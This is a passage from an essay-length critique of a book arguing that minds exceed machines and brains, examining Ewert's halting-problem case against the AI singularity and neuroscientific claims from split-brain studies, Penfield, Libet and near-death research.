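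Penrose saw a similar difficulty. According to Ewert, Penrose considered whether people run an extremely sophisticated algorithm and asked where it could have come from. He was unwilling to appeal to a divine origin, so he denied that the mind is computational and proposed that it draws on the collapse of quantum states. Ewert instead accepts that the mind runs an algorithm and that its origin is divine. He therefore doesn't need the weakest claim in Penrose's case, that mathematicians can know their own reasoning to be consistent.

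### A detector that a short program can improve

The contrarian program can be used to build a better algorithm, so it doesn't show that algorithms can build only lesser ones. Let D be a halting detector that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. Let C be a program that runs D on C's own code. If D answers "runs forever", C stops. If D answers "finishes" or gives no answer, C runs forever.

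- D can't answer "finishes", because C would then run forever and D would be wrong.
- D can't answer "runs forever", because C would then stop and D would be wrong.
- So D gives no answer, and C runs forever.

A new detector, D+, answers "runs forever" when asked about C and otherwise does whatever D does. D+ never errs, and it answers every question D answers, plus one more. A short program can write D+ by wrapping a few standard lines around D's code, without being able to detect halting itself. D+ has a contrarian program of its own, so the short program can then make D++, and so on without end. Turing studied sequences of this kind, made of systems of logic, in 1939.

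These improvements are trivial, and nobody would call D+ a superintelligence. But Ewert says that an AI can't build even a "slightly more intelligent" halting detector, and a single counterexample refutes that claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his own remark that any detector can be expanded.

The contrarian program does limit self-certification. Anyone who knows that D never errs can work out, as above, that C runs forever. If D could establish that it never errs, and could reproduce the same short argument, it would answer "runs forever" about C and be wrong. So a reliable detector that can reproduce the argument can't establish its own reliability. Gödel's second theorem sets a similar limit on proofs of consistency. A programmer could write "D never errs" into D's code, and it might be true, but a faulty detector could contain the same line.

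Ewert also overestimates how good a detector could be. He says that an algorithm could in principle judge "everything else except for itself". But if it missed only one program, or any finite number, someone could add the missing answers and have a complete solution to the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Every reliable detector therefore misses infinitely many programs and can always be improved.

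### Does the builder have to know?

In defence, Ewert argues that the builder of a more sophisticated intelligence must somehow know that the addition is correct. He says that builders who can't evaluate the addition don't know this, and that builders who can evaluate it are already that intelligent.

The builder of D+ doesn't need to know this, because if D is reliable then so is D+, whether or not anyone has checked. Ewert's dilemma also assumes that judging an answer takes as much intelligence as finding it, but in mathematics it often takes far less. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and reports that no human has read it through. *KI soll berühmtestes Problem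 der Mathematik gelöst haben* (Garud, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages and adds that even Alpöge doesn't fully understand it yet. The Lean community certified it within a day. In July, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and others had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

A proof checker can't find results like these, but it lets someone use a system far better than they are at finding proofs. They can trust each proof the checker accepts without having to judge the system as a whole.

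Ewert could reply that a machine that tried every possible proof in turn would have found this one eventually, so the AI has no ability that people with a simple computer lacked in principle. That is true, but his ranking of intelligences ignores speed, so it has little to do with the singularity. If two detectors answer the same questions, he has to count them as equals, even if one takes a second and the other a trillion years. People who expect a singularity care about that difference, because an AI that could answer only what people could answer in principle, but a million times faster, would still far outperform them.

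Ewert said in the interview that few people had noticed his argument yet, and no philosopher or computer scientist appears to have published a reply since. The closest is a listener's comment from March 2024 under the economist Robert Murphy's *Ep. 314 WInston Ewert Asks*. Ewert had remarked that ChatGPT writes poetry, so someone seemed to have worked out a step-by-step procedure for it. The listener objected that nobody at OpenAI had done that; they had written a procedure for producing something that can write poetry. The listener also said that neural networks don't work by algorithms, which is wrong, since a trained network runs as a long series of arithmetic steps. But the first point is good. DeepMind's engineers could not have beaten AlphaZero at Go, and they didn't prove that its moves were good, but had it learn by playing against itself.

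Such testing guarantees nothing, because a system can still fail on cases its makers never tried. Ewert's rule would be much more plausible if it were only that nobody can both build a superior intelligence and prove that it never errs. But the singularity doesn't depend on such a proof.

### Chaitin's limit

Ewert's claim is close to a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, whose endorsement the publisher printed. Chaitin proved that a program's length limits how much of the halting problem it can settle. In the 1970s he defined Ω as the probability that a program will eventually stop if coin tosses determine its code. The first *m* binary digits of Ω are enough to determine whether each program up to *m* bits long will stop. One can run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that stop, until the total reaches the value given by those digits. Any program of *m* bits or fewer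 that is still running then will never stop, because its probability would push the total above Ω.

Chaitin proved that a reliable program *n* bits long can determine at most *n* + *c* digits of Ω, where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. So no program can settle the halting question for all programs much longer than itself.

The series D, D+, D++ stays within this limit. Each new detector answers more questions than the last but is hardly longer, and it always fails to judge some programs only slightly longer than D. So a program that works only from its own code can improve forever without ever covering every program beyond a certain length. Ewert is right that some kind of ceiling exists, but it doesn't force each algorithm to be weaker than its builder.

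The limit is also far off. In the busy beaver game, people have worked out whether each machine with up to five states halts, and describing any one of these machines takes fewer than 50 bits. A large language model is at least billions of bits long, and the limit for a program of that length would still let it settle far more machines than people have.

Data from outside raise the ceiling further, because they let a program produce longer output. A training program of a few thousand lines can take in trillions of words and produce a model far longer than itself. The data must be relevant, since a file of coin tosses would add length without helping to predict which programs stop. Proofs and experimental results do help. AlphaZero, on the other hand, needed almost no data beyond the rules of the game. It improved by working out more of their consequences, which Chaitin's limit doesn't restrict.

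Testing against the world also matters to Ewert's claim about evolution. He criticises a well-known simulation by Richard Dawkins that evolves the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel", because the programmer had entered the phrase as its target. This is a fair complaint about the simulation as a model of nature. But animals evolve without a target. Some die in their surroundings while others survive and pass on their genes, so natural selection is not a simple program running on its own code. Whether it had enough time and variation to produce the human mind is a question for biologists, and the halting problem can't settle it. Even if Ewert's rule were true, it would lead only to a source that isn't an algorithm, and both God and the quantum processes that Penrose proposes would fit that description.

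### The predictions and the evidence of 2026

Ewert predicts that AI will keep getting closer to human ability without matching it. He wrote the chapter before ChatGPT came out, and he thinks the progress since then has borne him out. But people who expect a superintelligence also expected AI to improve. Ewert differs from them in predicting that it will never reach human ability, and he agreed in the interview that a singularity would refute him.

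In the same interview, in early 2025, he said that people were "absolutely" smarter than current algorithms and accepted that they were far better at finding mathematical proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, like Goldbach's conjecture, is equivalent to a halting question, since mathematicians know how to write a program that would stop only if the hypothesis were false. The question had been open since 1859. McBurnett quotes Alpöge's own account: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Ewert could say that people would have got there eventually, but if he allows them unlimited time, it is hard to see what result could count against his ceiling.

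Proving the Riemann hypothesis isn't a singularity, because it isn't the same as building better AI. But if AI were nearing a ceiling at human ability, its progress would probably slow, and in mathematics there is no sign of that. Fortune dates the run of results from mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Less than a year later, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof followed by the end of November 2026.

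## The evidence offered that the mind is more than the brain

Other arguments in the book draw on neuroscience and mathematics rather than on what computers can do. On the Mind Matters panel, Marks named split-brain patients, electrical stimulation of the brain and Benjamin Libet's timing experiments as "accumulating scientific evidence" for dualism. He also finds near-death experiences compelling.

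Menuge was more careful, conceding on the same panel that the evidence "under-determines the metaphysics", meaning that people can interpret it from several positions and it refutes none of them outright. He still thinks some findings fit dualism, hylomorphism or idealism better than they fit physicalism. Egnor's interviewer on Mind Matters (2024) described him as holding that neuroscience can confirm or disconfirm the rival accounts to varying degrees.

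These views are compatible, because a finding can be consistent with two theories and still favour the one that gave more reason to expect it. By that standard, one of Menuge's own examples gives dualism little support. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can learn to turn their attention away from the urge to check a locked door, and in time their brains change. Menuge sees this as evidence of the mind's power over the brain. But physicalists think the brain directs attention, and they expect brain activity to change the brain, as it does when someone practises the piano.

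Krouse argued from how little anyone knows about the brain. He said researchers can record from all of the roughly 300 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* but still can't trace how the worm turns sensation into movement. That is a good reason for modesty about the human brain, but not for suspecting a non-physical mind, because the same reasoning would suggest that the worm has one too.

### Split-brain patients

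Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, so that seizures can't spread between them. Marks reasons that if every brain comes with a mind, cutting a brain in two should produce two minds. But patients are still "the same person" after the operation, so he concludes that the mind is more than the brain.

In daily life the patients do behave like one person, and they say they feel unchanged. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found stranger behavior in the laboratory. (Marks calls Sperry a brain surgeon, but he was a neurobiologist.) Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually does the talking. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient called Joe who was shown the word "Texas"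 on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why. In another test, Joe guessed aloud at a number that only his right hemisphere had seen, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him until he got it right.

Sperry took such results to mean that each hemisphere had its own consciousness. He thought that conscious experience affects what the brain does, but he didn't think this made him a dualist. He subtitled *Mind-Brain Interaction* (1980) "Mentalism, yes; dualism, no".

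Later experiments made the evidence harder to interpret. Split-brain patients can usually report that a light has flashed and where, whichever side it appears on and whichever hand they respond with. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) asked a patient known as DDC whether two briefly shown shapes were the same. He did well when both appeared on one side, but was only guessing when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the two-sided trials, compared with 21% of the one-sided trials, and said the two-sided ones were easier. In a second experiment, which made him deal with the two sides one after the other, he could combine them. Pinto and colleagues suggest that the operation splits automatic processing and leaves conscious processing unified, though they can't rule out that DDC has lost insight into his own performance.

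In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, found much less unity in three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely. When someone touched one of patient TJ's hands, she could point to the spot with the thumb of that hand in all 26 trials. When she had to show the matching spot on her other hand, she succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, no better than chance. With an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there. A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum, and six years after his operation he passed every test as if it were whole.

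The best physicalist account starts from the fact that the operation leaves the connections beneath the hemispheres intact. Information may cross there, and one hemisphere may also pick up cues from movements the other makes. These links might hold one mind together or let two minds cooperate so well that nobody notices. De Haan and his eleven co-authors, who come from rival camps, agree that the evidence can't yet settle which. They propose asking each hemisphere to choose silently among four options and reading the choices from a brain scan, since two independent minds should often choose differently.

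If they did, Marks's argument would lose its premise. If they didn't, physicalists could still point to the remaining connections, and BT's case suggests that even a small connection can do a lot. The findings are also awkward for Menuge, who thinks that one simple subject has all of a person's experiences and is wholly present wherever the body has sensation. TJ's subject would then be present in both hands, but it can't compare what the two hands feel. Menuge could say that the subject needs the brain's wiring to make the comparison, but then the wiring explains why most people's experience is unified.

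Salvo's review of the book adds the opposite case, of conjoined twins who share brain tissue and can move each other's limbs but have separate selves. Physicalists would expect the twins to have two minds, since each has most of a brain to herself.

### Penfield's electrodes

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal in the mid-twentieth century, operated on about a thousand people with epilepsy, many of them awake. The brain feels no pain, so he could stimulate it with an electrode and ask what happened. According to Egnor, whom Hall (2016) quotes in *How Neuroscience Points to Dualism*, the current could move a muscle or evoke a sensation, a memory or a vivid emotion, but it never evoked abstract thought. Menuge adds that when Penfield made patients move, he couldn't make them think they had done it themselves. Penfield began as a materialist and ended as a dualist, and Egnor likewise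 concludes that reason and will are not in the brain, so an electrode can't find them there.

Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead* accepts the observations and compares the electrode to someone hammering on one piano key. That produces only noise, but it doesn't show that pianos can't play melodies. If reasoning depends on precisely timed activity across many regions, a burst of current at one point shouldn't produce it. Egnor also reports that stimulation could stop abstract thought. Physicalists expect this, but dualists have to add that the mind needs the brain to reason.

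The claim about the will has fared worse. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients whose brains they had stimulated electrically during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, made patients want to move a hand or speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved although their muscles had done nothing. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made them move without knowing it. So Penfield's patients may have disowned their movements because his electrode set off the muscles without engaging the regions that produce the sense of intending to move. Egnor could answer that an urge isn't a decision, a distinction that Libet's experiments address.

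### Libet and "free won't"

In 1983 Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they liked while watching a spot of light move around a clock face. Afterwards the participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movements. Cooper (2024) reports in *How Neuroscience Disproved Free Will and Then Proved It Again*, an extract from her chapter, that the build-up began about 350 milliseconds before the urge and the movement came 150 to 200 milliseconds after it. Many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is conscious of deciding.

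Libet didn't think this abolished free will. His participants said they had sometimes felt an urge and decided at the last moment not to move. He proposed that the short gap before the movement leaves time for a conscious veto, which some writers call "free won't". Marks, a former smoker, gives the example of refusing a cigarette he hadn't chosen to crave. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a later experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which a computer detected the readiness potential and flashed a stop signal. People could cancel the movement if the signal came more than 200 milliseconds before it.

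The veto is evidence for dualism only if nothing in the brain produces it. Marks reported Egnor as saying that no research yet existed on brain signals that cause free won't, though he allowed that some might come. *Salvo*'s reviewer goes further and asks why brain waves appear before a decision to act but not before a veto. Cooper's chapter contains the answer for the 1983 study. The equipment needed a movement to trigger the recording, so there was no recording when someone decided not to move.

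In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) had people respond to coloured cues by pressing a key. Depending on the cue, people had to press at once, wait as briefly as possible before pressing, or choose freely between the two. Between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the cue appeared, brain activity was stronger on average when people went on to choose the fast response than when they chose to hold back. There was no such difference when the cue dictated the response. This suggests that the state of the brain beforehand influences the choice to hold back.

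The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used data from only 13 people and didn't correct the results for the number of comparisons. It also tested a brief delay, which isn't the same as refusing to act. Something can also influence a choice without determining it. The title therefore overstates the findings, but Egnor's claim that there was no research was out of date a decade before the book appeared.

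The readiness potential has come to look less like a decision. In Aaron Schurger's account, which Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) explain in *Probing for intentions*, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another moves when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers align many recordings by the moment of movement and average them. Because each recording ends with a crossing, the average rises smoothly even though no decision started the rise.

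To test how the signal relates to awareness, Gavenas and colleagues interrupted people with a tone at random moments and asked whether they had been preparing to move. After excluding trials in which people moved too soon after the tone to have stopped, they found no greater build-up before the tone when people said yes than when they said no. Other models can also produce the gradual rise, so Schurger's account isn't established, but the signal is now poor evidence that the brain has decided before the person has.

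Cooper is therefore right that Libet didn't disprove free will, and she concludes only that people should be cautious about what such experiments show. Marks goes further and counts them as evidence for dualism, but the veto doesn't show that something outside the brain is doing the vetoing. Random drift across a threshold is a physical process, and many philosophers who think the mind is physical also believe in free will.

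### Near-death experiences

Near-death experiences could provide much stronger evidence, because physicalism would be very hard to defend if someone saw accurately while their brain was inactive. In *Prof*, an extract from his chapter, Habermas (2024) counts more than 110 cases in which others later corroborated what people said they had seen while their hearts had stopped. In *Near Death* (2024), another extract, he writes of revived patients who reported dates and numbers that proved correct. Habermas is a professor of divinity who told Mind Matters (2023) that he has contributed to 50 books, usually on the resurrection of Jesus.

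Marks used to dismiss reports of near-death experiences and now finds them compelling. He mentions a girl blind from birth who could see during her experience, and patients who described the colour of a doctor's shoes or events in another room. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told him that drugs could produce experiences that feel just as real. Marks answered, correctly, that drugs don't explain accurate details. The usual physiological explanations, such as Fisher's in *Near-Death Experiences*, which traces the tunnel of light to a visual system starved of resources, account for the visions but don't explain how patients could
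 describe such details accurately.

Physicalists have to question the reports to explain the details. Patients may see or hear things before they lose consciousness or as they regain it, and then misplace them in time. They may later remember something they heard as something they saw. They may also learn details from relatives and staff, and they often tell their stories years afterwards. A collection of 110 successes doesn't show how many patients got the details wrong, because few people write up the errors. The best-known research on blind people has some of these problems. In the 1990s Kenneth Ring and Sharon Cooper interviewed 31 blind or severely sight-impaired people, 14 of them blind from birth, and most reported some kind of vision. But the interviews often came long after the event, independent confirmation was rare, and Ring and Cooper themselves doubted that the experience was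 sight in the ordinary sense.

An obvious test is to hide something where a patient could see it only from above. Sam Parnia, a critical-care doctor, tried this with colleagues in a study called AWARE, published in 2014. They put up about 1,000 shelves, each holding an image that faced the ceiling, in 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria. The hospitals recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. The team interviewed 140 survivors, 101 of them in depth. Nine had had a near-death experience, and two remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. Both had been in rooms without a shelf, as had 78% of all the patients, so the images could not be used to check the two accounts.

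One of the two, a 57-year-old man, said he had watched from a corner of the ceiling and heard an automated voice call for a shock. Hospital records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator that speaks. Parnia's team estimated he had been aware for up to three minutes after his heart stopped. Magis Center's *Science, Medicine, and Near Death Experiences*, a sympathetic survey, calls the study excellent. But the man may simply have heard the voice, and nobody was recording his brain activity.

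A second study, AWARE II, reported in 2023 on 567 cardiac arrests in 25 hospitals, mostly in the United States and Britain. This time a tablet computer above the patient's head showed images, and headphones repeated the names of three fruits. Fifty-three patients survived, and 28 were well enough for an interview. Eleven of these had memories or perceptions that suggested some consciousness during the arrest. None could identify the image, and one identified the fruits, which requires hearing and a working brain.

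Because so few people could be asked, this failure isn't strong evidence against out-of-body sight. The recordings of brain activity are more damaging to the book's case. Menuge said that patients report experiences from a time when there was "no detectable brain function". In AWARE II, near-normal rhythms returned in some patients' brains as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. The brain can therefore be active while the heart is stopped and staff are giving chest compressions, and most of the celebrated cases have no recording that could show whether it was.

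If true, the reports would also pose problems for views defended in the book. Menuge notes that hylomorphists would struggle to explain how someone has sensations without using the senses. Substance dualists would find that easier, but they would have to explain why people go blind when their eyes fail if the soul can see without them.

### Infinity and the perfect triangle

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's argument needs no patients. On the panel, Marks gave a version of it that runs roughly as follows:

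1. Some things that people think about, such as infinity or a perfect triangle, are not physical. Any triangle that someone draws has lines with some width, and a perfect one doesn't.
2. People can grasp these things.
3. Only something at least partly non-physical could grasp them.
4. So people are at least partly non-physical.

Many philosophers accept the first premise, though some think mathematical objects don't exist. Marks came close to that view when he called infinity and the ideal triangle "things which don't exist". If he is right, the mind has nothing non-physical to be in contact with.

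The argument depends on its third premise, which faces the same objection as Madden's argument about modus ponens, that a thought needn't share the properties of what it is about. Thinking about dinosaurs doesn't require any part of the thinker to be extinct. People can also understand that the whole numbers never end by seeing that one can always add 1, and a finite brain could represent that rule. Computers can likewise check proofs about infinite sets by following finitely many symbols. Bringsjord would presumably deny that computers grasp anything, but then the argument would depend on what grasping is rather than on the abstractness of triangles.

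The premise reflects a serious puzzle that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised in 1973. Mathematical objects have no location and cause nothing, so it is unclear how anyone comes to know about them. Physicalists have no agreed solution, but a soul doesn't help, because if triangles cause nothing, they can't affect a soul either.

In a related argument, Menuge said that a mathematician can follow a proof that non-computable functions exist, so the mind's ability to recognise truth seems to exceed the brain's ability to compute. This confuses proving that no algorithm computes a function with computing the function. The mathematician does only the first, and a computer can check the proof.

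Pat Flynn, the panel's host, thought Bringsjord's chapter developed a better argument by the philosopher James Ross. Everything a calculator has ever done fits the rule of addition, but it also fits a rule that gives the same answers as addition for every sum anyone will ever enter and 5 for all the rest. Ross argued that nothing physical about the calculator determines which rule it follows. He concluded that human thinking can't be a purely physical process, because people are definitely adding when they add.

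This argument is about thinking itself, so it doesn't infer what the thinker is made of from what a thought is about. Its weak point is the claim that human thought is definite in a way that physical processes aren't. Ross adapted the example from Saul Kripke, who used it to raise the same doubt about people, because nothing in a person's past thoughts or feelings seems to rule out the odd rule either. If that is right, an immaterial mind has the problem too. Ross replied that nobody can consistently deny that thought is definite, because the denial would itself have to be a definite thought. Many physicalists agree that people really do add, but say that a brain process counts as adding because of the function that learning or evolution has given it. They have not yet shown in detail how a history of learning or evolution could determine one rule and exclude all its rivals.
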